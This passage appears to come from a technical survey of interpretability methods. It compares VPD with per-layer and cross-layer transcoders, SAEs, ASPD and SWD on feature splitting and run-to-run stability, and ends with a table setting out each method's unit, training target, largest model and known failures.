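If a method splits general features into narrower ones whenever it has spare capacity, it should use more units when more are available. VPD uses between 6,500 and 7,000 units whatever its capacity, and its sparsity and accuracy hardly change either. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same behaviour in every other model they have decomposed, including toy models and a small model trained on stories. They ran the same count on per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, and nearly all the latents were in use at both sizes.

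The larger transcoders might also use more latents because they found features the smaller ones missed. To check, the researchers compared units between dictionaries and counted two as a match if the cosine similarity of their write directions exceeded 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the larger one, which is what splitting would produce. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

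VPD's 2.7% is weaker evidence than the flat count, because the percentage relies on matching. Even between runs that differ only in their random starting values, the best match for a write direction averages 0.48, which is below the threshold. A subcomponent with no match can't have two, so the percentage may be low partly because results vary between runs.

Ordinary transcoders are much more stable between runs than VPD. The average best match between two runs was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones, compared with about 0.5 for VPD's read and write directions. When transcoders were trained to preserve the model's predictions, their averages fell to 0.44 and 0.35, so the training goal seems to explain much of the difference. Matching an MLP's whole output leaves fewer equally good solutions than matching only the part that affects the prediction.

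Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness, though, because two transcoders can agree and both be wrong. In Olah's example of the memorised list, training favours the same shortcut in every run. Still, researchers who want to name a feature that others can find again have a practical reason to prefer ordinary transcoders.

All of these results for VPD come from its own developers, and the full comparison with transcoders covers one model with 67 million parameters. Cao and colleagues tested single matrices in larger models and found VPD's parts harder to recognise than transcoder latents in most tests, though their settings may have put VPD at a disadvantage. None of the tests compares VPD directly with SAEs trained on the same model.

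### The methods side by side

The table lists the largest model each method has been applied to in the work described so far, and notes where a method has split only part of that model. Its description of the failure of transcoders is based on *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and Olah's toy model.

| Method | Unit | What training fits | Covers attention? | Largest model | Main known failure |
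|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | A latent with a direction in one set of activations | Those activations | Outputs of attention layers, but not why heads attend where they do | GPT-4, one layer | Latents can reflect patterns in the data that the model doesn't compute with |
| Per-layer transcoder | A latent with one read and one write direction | One MLP's output, from its input | No | Gemma 3 27B | Can reach the right output by a different computation; many latents copy neurons |
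| Cross-layer transcoder | A latent with one read direction and separate write directions for its own layer and every later one | The outputs of all MLPs | No | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Can skip steps that the model takes |
| VPD | A rank-one piece of one matrix | The model's predictions when unneeded pieces are removed, and the original weights | Yes, including queries and keys | A four-layer model with 67 million parameters | Fails under strong attacks; pieces differ between runs |
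| ASPD | A rank-one piece tied to an SAE latent | One matrix's output and the residual stream | Yes | GPT-2 small; one matrix of Qwen3-8B | Can inherit feature splitting from the SAE |
| SWD | A unit with few connections | One matrix's output | Yes | GPT-2 small; one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B | Has too few units to separate features in superposition |
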